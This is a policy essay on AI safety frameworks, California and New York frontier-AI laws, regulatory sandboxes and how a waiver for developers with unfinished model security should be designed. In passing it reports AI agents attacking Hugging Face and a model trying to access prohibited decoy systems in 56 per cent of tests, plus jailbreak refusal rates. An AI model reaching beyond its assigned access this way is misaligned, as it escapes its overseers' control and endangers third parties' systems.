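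Soon afterwards, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

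The pause supports Anthropic's claim that it would still consider stopping when the policy did not require it. Pausing puts a company at a serious competitive disadvantage when, by Amodei's account, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. But Anthropic chose both the higher standard and the length of the delay, and it can change either.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

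OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. For a Critical model, OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development and a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Safeguards during development, once a model reaches Critical |
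| 18 August | Announced that it was slowing development; it paused some training for two weeks | A halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, during development and before release |
| From 3 September | Released Astra in stages, with its advanced cyber features restricted | The same |

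OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its August conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the restrictions that followed. On a literal reading, the duties for a Critical model had not yet begun, because OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. OpenAI was more cautious than the text required because it acted while still uncertain.

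The framework was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. During the pause, the company improved its monitoring, its network controls and the isolation of models in training, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*.

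By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had paused part of its work while the level was uncertain, but it restarted its largest training run of this kind on 28 August and was training when it confirmed the level four days later. This is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate Critical safeguards by then. The 2025 text contained no list of them, so OpenAI had to set the standard before it could judge whether its precautions were good enough.

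OpenAI had evidence that the precautions worked. It gave models difficult tasks and checked whether they tried to access prohibited systems, including decoys known as honeypots. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56 per cent of comparable tests without production safeguards, whereas Astra stayed within its assigned task. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

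Whether that is enough depends on what an attacker can do with the requests that succeed and how quickly OpenAI notices them. The framework does not specify an acceptable failure rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

OpenAI also restricted what customers could do, giving the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even on tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI risked annoying paying customers, which suggests that it did not treat its framework as mere publicity.

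The main weakness is that OpenAI produced the tests, set the standard and decided that Astra had met it, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal advisory group recommends safeguards but management makes the final decision.

### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A cluster of 10,000 chips that would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days would need about 230 days to reach California's. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer.

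Only "large frontier developers", with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, have to publish a framework. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot get below the limit by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But because the limit applies to the previous year's revenue, a developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not have to publish a framework until 2028, however powerful its models were. Until then it would have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious safety incidents.

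New York first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the final RAISE Act, the state dropped that ban and adopted most of California's approach.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
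| Revenue of developers that need a framework | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

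Illinois's SB 315 also builds on the developer's framework but adds independent audits. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or failed to install a promised safeguard, which a state official reading a website would probably miss. But if the auditor measures the company against its own framework, a vague framework is easier to satisfy than a precise one. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review about once a year, and its policy limits that review to whether the company followed its procedures.

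The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most $1 million for one violation in California, but up to $600 million under the EU's limit of 3 per cent of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than the fine. But the fine alone would rarely be reason enough to delay a major model.

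### A standard the company can rewrite

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to about ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the protection of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The law does not state how dangerous a model may be or how strong a safeguard must be. A developer that skips a test it promised breaks the law, but it can lawfully promise less.

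California's law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, dropping the pause commitment would have been a material change, and the company would have had to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the day the changes took effect (Anthropic, 2026), so the law would not have required it to do anything more.

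A company can even avoid amending its framework by writing the exception in from the start. If the framework required by law included a clause like OpenAI's on careless rivals, using that clause would count as compliance. The company would have written its own waiver and could decide when the conditions were met. SB 53 does not require a state official to approve the exception first.

Developers can also choose which of their promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first to create a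 weaker document of this kind, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

There is a sensible reason for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework, since companies would publish fewer ambitious goals if each one became a legal duty. But customers and journalists mostly read the voluntary policy, while the state can penalise a developer only for departing from the legal framework.

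Even so, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore lower its standard openly, as long as it does not claim to still meet the old one. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it. Staff are the most likely to know that a test was skipped or that management overruled a warning.

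Under Anthropic's internal rules, the board must approve changes to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

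Outside reviewers may be a stronger restraint, because they can compare a company's claims with its private data. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold, and five days later the company announced that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, and it withheld some of the forecasts behind its decision. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions.

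Developers can also try to change the laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, but in autumn 2026 a leaked draft of a federal bill it had shared with Congress would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because so much state law would have been lost. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a stricter federal system, in which companies would assess the risks before training a new model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. California and New York can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but neither law lets officials stop a dangerous model that complies with it.

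## Writing a waiver into an AI law

California and New York let each developer write most of its own safety standard, so a developer that cannot meet its standard can change it. A law that set the standard would need a rule for developers that are not ready to meet it. The United States has no such federal law. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam noted in late November 2026 that several bills would require audits, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but that none had passed. Even so, lawmakers and companies have proposed or created several kinds of relief for AI.

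### Sandboxes for AI products

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products while officials relax some of the rules. Utah created one for AI in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, and Texas followed with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version in the *SANDBOX Act* (2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a waiver of competition law that would let developers coordinate on safety.

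| Relief | Ground | Who decides | Length | Renewals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Benefits outweigh risks | Federal agencies, with appeal to a White House official | 2 years | Up to four, of 2 years each | Not enacted |
| Utah | Supervised testing of an AI product | The state's AI office | Up to 1 year | One, of up to 1 year | In operation |
| Texas | Testing with a plan to limit harm | The state's Department of Information Resources | Up to 3 years | For good cause | In force since January 2026 |
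| Antitrust waiver | Coordination on AI safety | Congress or the competition authorities | Not settled | Not settled | Under debate |

The Utah and Texas programmes are for companies trying out products, and neither deals with the security of the largest models. Utah can lower a participant's fines or give it time to correct a violation. Texas promises not to punish a participant for breaking the waived rules during the test, but the Texas act's bans on harmful uses of AI still apply.

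Cruz's bill would go further. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, it would free developers from "outdated or inflexible federal rules". A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would forward the request to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would have 90 days to answer and could ask for 30 more. If it did not answer, the director would presume it had no objection. If it refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway.

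Treating silence as consent is risky when agencies are slow. The EPA missed its 90-day deadline in 89 per cent of its decisions on small refineries, and under Cruz's bill many of those petitions could have gone ahead without the agency's view.

The grounds are also broad. An applicant must explain how its product's benefits outweigh the risks, and those benefits can include greater efficiency in its own business, which almost any company could claim. Officials must weigh the risks of harm to people's health and safety, physical damage to consumers' property, and unfair or deceptive trade. The list does not separately include national security or model theft.

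After the first two years, the director would have to renew a waiver on request unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. Four renewals would bring the total to ten years. NCLC, an American consumer-law organisation, joined a letter opposing the bill partly for this reason. Each year the director would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress would consider it under a fast procedure. It makes sense to learn from experiments, but the participants would have agreed to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and to reduce known risks, so their record would be weak evidence about companies that made no such promises.

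PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act* lists the bill as still in committee, where it was in June 2026. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Cruz would need their support to revive the bill.

### A waiver so that rivals can slow down together

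Most waivers let a company take less care, but Amodei wants one that would let companies take more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that some of this would need government support to be legal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or slow innovation, and that an agreement to slow AI development can look like either.

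The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said the company did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

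The two companies may have different activities in mind. American competition authorities said in 2014 that rivals could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that a useful model for sharing information about threats, but says it probably doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two developers that exchange descriptions of an attack can still compete as hard as before. But if they agree that neither will release a new model before September, their customers have to wait for both, whatever the reason for the agreement.

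A proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff deals mainly with the easier case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal would let companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. However, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

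Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, which together could shut out new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, made a similar objection. They have a point, since an agreement between today's leading developers could also protect their lead. A government could reduce that danger by setting the pace itself, publishing the terms and letting any developer take part.

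The Justice Department already offers more limited relief. A company can describe a planned collaboration and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer works like a promise not to bring a case, but private parties can still sue. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection. As of early December, no exemption appears to have become law.

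### A developer whose security is not ready

To see what a waiver would do, suppose Congress passes a law that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If tests show that such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help, its developer must protect the model's parameters against theft by well-funded attackers. The developer may not release the model or use it internally until it has done so.

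A developer's new model passes that capability threshold in March. Its security work will take another 180 days, so it asks for a waiver.

The regulator is in a stronger position than the EPA was in 1972. If it refuses a waiver, the developer can put the parameters in offline storage, finish the work and keep selling its older models. That may cost a lot, but it delays one product rather than closing an industry. The developer therefore has more reason to expect a refusal.

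Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, identify several choices in designing this kind of relief: what evidence an applicant must supply, who judges it, how long relief lasts, whether the criteria are fixed or flexible, and whether relief is automatic. Each choice changes what a developer does long before it applies for relief.

### Acceptable grounds and duties that always apply

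A loose law might grant relief whenever compliance is "not yet feasible". A developer could then qualify by putting its best engineers on the next model and starting its security work late. A ground such as national security would be even looser, as the presidential exemption from toxic air limits showed.

A strict law would grant waivers only for causes outside the developer's control, such as a supplier's failure to deliver security hardware on time. It could also require developers to file a security plan before training began. The regulator could then compare the plan with what the developer did, which would make a late claim of good faith hard to defend. The developer would order equipment early and keep the paperwork, but it would also be tempted to blame suppliers for its own delays, so the regulator would need to check the order dates.

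Some duties should stay in force under any waiver. A developer that can apply for relief from every duty has no reason to leave testing, incident reports or whistleblower protection out of its request. If the law allows relief only from the security deadline, the regulator still learns what the model can do and whether anything has gone wrong. The ban on publishing the model's parameters should also stay, because securing them after publication would be pointless.

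Lawmakers also have to consider the specialist companies that build products on the developer's model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for specialists alone can make products less safe. In a simple version of the paper's economic model, a developer and a specialist each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each adds 0.5, so the product's total safety is 1.0.

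Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9. The developer can choose to add nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.9 alone. The specialist earns 0.9 and spends 0.81, so it stays in business. But the product is less safe than it was without the rule. If the law also required the developer to add 0.5, safety would return to 1.0.

A waiver that relieved only the developer would recreate the weaker arrangement. The model assumes that a specialist can make up for what the developer leaves out. That is plausible for filters on harmful answers but not for theft, because a customer can do nothing to protect parameters stored on the developer's computers.

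### Proof, and who judges it

Under a loose rule, a developer could support its waiver request with only a letter describing its difficulties, and it would leave out any money or staff it could have spent on them. A strict rule would require purchase records, internal security reports and the results of an attempted break-in by outside testers. The testing would give the developer a reason to find its security weaknesses before the testers did.

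A different kind of law could remove the need for such proof by putting the burden on the government. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft federal bill under which officials could stop a model only if they could foresee a risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. A developer subject to that power would seldom need a waiver, because it could keep operating until the government won in court.

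If a waiver requires strict proof, a developer that expects to be refused may argue instead that its model never passed the threshold. The evidence is often ambiguous enough to allow that argument. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold for AI research although they had similar data. Two competent teams can also get different results because one gives the model better tools or more time.

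Car emission tests could be gamed, but they measured quantities that engineers agreed on, such as grams of carbon monoxide. Experts may disagree about what a capability test shows, so an AI law needs a rule for those cases. It could apply the security duty whenever an independent tester cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took some precautions on that basis with Astra. Some harmless models would then need expensive protection, but developers would gain less from poor testing.

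Who decides on waivers determines where a developer puts its effort. If a politician can decide alone, the developer will hire lobbyists, but if specialists review the request first, as they did for methyl bromide, it will have to show them why its work needs 180 days rather than 90. An official should still make the final decision and be accountable for it. If the agency misses its deadline, the application should fail, but the developer should be able to ask a court to order a prompt decision. Without that option, an understaffed agency could reject good applications by ignoring them.

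Waiver applications are harder to judge because so few companies are regulated. METR lists only twelve with published safety frameworks, and an official may find just two or three whose security resembles the applicant's. That is too few for a reliable average, so the official must rely heavily on the applicant's own account. The same companies will also return with other requests, and the government may buy their models. But a rival that has finished its own security work knows what is possible and has good reason to object to a weak application, so the regulator should invite its comments.

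### Conditions, publicity and price

An unconditional waiver would let the developer sell the model as if it had complied. The developer would have little reason to hurry and would probably ask for a renewal. Under strict conditions, it could run the model only on isolated computers, with a few approved staff, and would have to complete a stated part of the security work each month. It could not use the model to help train a more capable one. The developer would get some value from the model during the waiver, but much less than from finishing the work.

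Someone has to check these conditions from inside the company. Amodei has proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, so the arrangement is at least practical.

Announcing an AI waiver can create a security risk that announcing a refinery waiver does not. If the regulator immediately discloses that a developer cannot yet protect a dangerous model, thieves will know which developer to target. The industry is so small that even an anonymous notice would reveal a lot. But if all waivers stay secret, a developer can ask for favours that its rivals and the public will never see. A reasonable compromise is to inform a committee of Congress at once and publish the developer's name, the grounds for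 the waiver and the reviewers' advice when the waiver ends. Developers will think harder before making a weak claim if they know it will be published.

The price of relief affects how well developers prepare. Suppose doing the security work on time costs $100 million more than doing it late, because it takes engineers away from other products. If the regulator refuses relief to an unprepared developer, the developer loses $10 million a day for 180 days, or $1.8 billion. The table shows the average cost of being unprepared.

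| Chance of relief | Cost if relief is free | Cost if relief costs $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $900 million | $990 million |
| 90% | $180 million | $342 million |
| 95% | $90 million | $261 million |
| 100% | 0 | $180 million |

If relief is free, the developer can expect to gain by not spending the $100 million on preparation only if it is more than about 94 per cent sure of getting relief. This agrees with Kleit's finding that early work falls sharply only when relief is close to certain. With a fee of more than about $560,000 a day, preparation would be cheaper than relief even if relief were guaranteed.

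A fee does not protect the model, though, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve requests, as with the payments for Nvidia's chips. The regulator could instead require the developer to stop training more capable models until its security is ready, which would deprive the developer of something it values and also limit the danger. The EPA can move waived biofuel volumes to other refiners, but an AI regulator has no similar option because other companies cannot guard the developer's model for it.

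### Why a year means something different for AI

The carmakers' suspension lasted one year, and a presidential exemption from toxic air limits lasts two. An exempted plant emits roughly what it emitted before, but an AI developer may build much more capable models while a waiver is in force.

The usual measure of this growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, then after t days it has grown by this factor:

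growth = 2^(t / 122)

The horizon grows about 2.8-fold over 180 days and 64-fold, or six doublings, over two years. If a developer's best model could complete a task of eight working hours at the start, its best model after 180 days would be able to complete one of about 22 hours. After two years, it would be able to complete one of 512 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work.

The four-month figure comes from two 2026 estimates. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a faster rate for recent models and a slower one for the whole record.

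| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 180 days | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 4.1 times | About 290 times |
| 4 months | UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, rounded | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 1.9 times | 13 times |

The two-year figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, so no law should be based on any one of them. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level at least one model had already reached. Nor does danger rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. But even at the slowest rate, the horizon nearly doubles in 180 days.

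These figures are a strong argument against waivers that cover everything a developer makes. A single model's parameters don't change during the waiver, although better software around it can make it more useful, but the developer's next model could be much more capable. A waiver should therefore name one model and end on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer trains a model that passes a higher threshold. Under a two-year waiver for the whole company, the developer would apply once and then use it to cover several generations of models.

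Slow decisions cause the same problem. The SANDBOX Act allows up to 179 days to forward an application, review it with one extension and draw up the agreement. If the best models' horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 2.8-fold before the waiver began. If the regulator took three years, as a full methyl bromide round does, the horizon would double nine times.

But faster progress in models doesn't speed up security work. The developer may need to rebuild parts of a data centre or wait for new equipment, so a 30-day limit would only lead to repeated applications. Three 60-day terms would suit a 180-day job. The regulator would renew the waiver only if the developer had finished the work due in each term, and could not renew it after the third.

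Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, a developer could treat the first grant as the start of a ten-year arrangement. If the waiver could be renewed only twice, the developer would have to plan for it to end, but might also ask Congress for more time as the final date approached. The EU postponed its high-risk duties late, so the developer could reasonably expect Congress to consider the request. The final date is more credible if a developer that misses it has to lock up only one model, because Congress then has less reason to step in.

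### A stolen model cannot be recalled

If thieves copy a model's parameters during a waiver, revoking the waiver afterwards does not help, because the thieves can still make more copies, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. Revoking it is also too late if the developer publishes the parameters and later discovers what the model can do. By contrast, a regulator that wrongly lets a factory pollute can at least stop the pollution afterwards.

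In International Harvester, the judges thought that wrongly refusing relief would do more harm than wrongly granting it. Under the invented AI law, wrongly granting a waiver does more harm, because it may give a hostile state a powerful cyberweapon, while a company that is wrongly refused loses some months of sales.

Relief should therefore depend mainly on how well the developer can protect the model during the waiver, and much less on how close the developer is to finishing. A developer that is one week from finishing but keeps the model's parameters on poorly guarded computers is a worse candidate than one that needs six months but has secured its model.

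### Should there be any relief at all?

Few companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations are small in the ordinary sense, which weakens the usual case for generous relief, that small developers find fixed costs harder to bear. Training at that level takes about 55 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $110 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company could still spend most of its money on training and have little left for security. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter duties for some companies, such as requiring reports from them but not the same tests. This works for paperwork but not for protection against theft, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever its developer earns.

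Defensive research is a better reason for a waiver. A model that can find unknown software flaws can help hospitals, banks and software companies repair them before an attacker exploits them, and 180 days is a long time to leave such a tool unused. But the developer could provide most of that benefit under strict conditions. Its staff could search for flaws on isolated computers and send the results to the software's owners, without giving anyone else access to the model.

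Lawmakers may also put the threshold in the wrong place. Arnold and Bernardo expect this to happen by default as methods change, and want regular reviews with a stated purpose that limits how far officials can move the threshold. They also suggest exempting a model that has not materially added to a risk after months of use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as wise but very slow, which is a fair reason to let officials make such corrections without waiting for a new statute. But a wrong threshold is wrong for every developer with a similar model, so changing it for all of them is fairer than giving a waiver to the one that applied.

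Opponents of any waiver can point out that a developer chooses when to train a model and can prepare months ahead. A government has a much better claim to an escape clause because it cannot choose when a pandemic or a war begins. A developer can also wait without going out of business. This argument seems right for ordinary delays in security work, whether the company is a leader or a follower, since either can avoid the problem by starting earlier.

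A complete ban on relief would still be hard to sustain. Sooner or later a flaw will turn up in equipment that every developer uses, and they will all fall out of compliance on the same day through no fault of their own. If the law doesn't provide for this, officials will probably stop enforcing it for a while, as European finance ministers did with the deficit limit in 2003. Developers would then get relief without the isolated computers, outside evaluators or end date that a written waiver could require.
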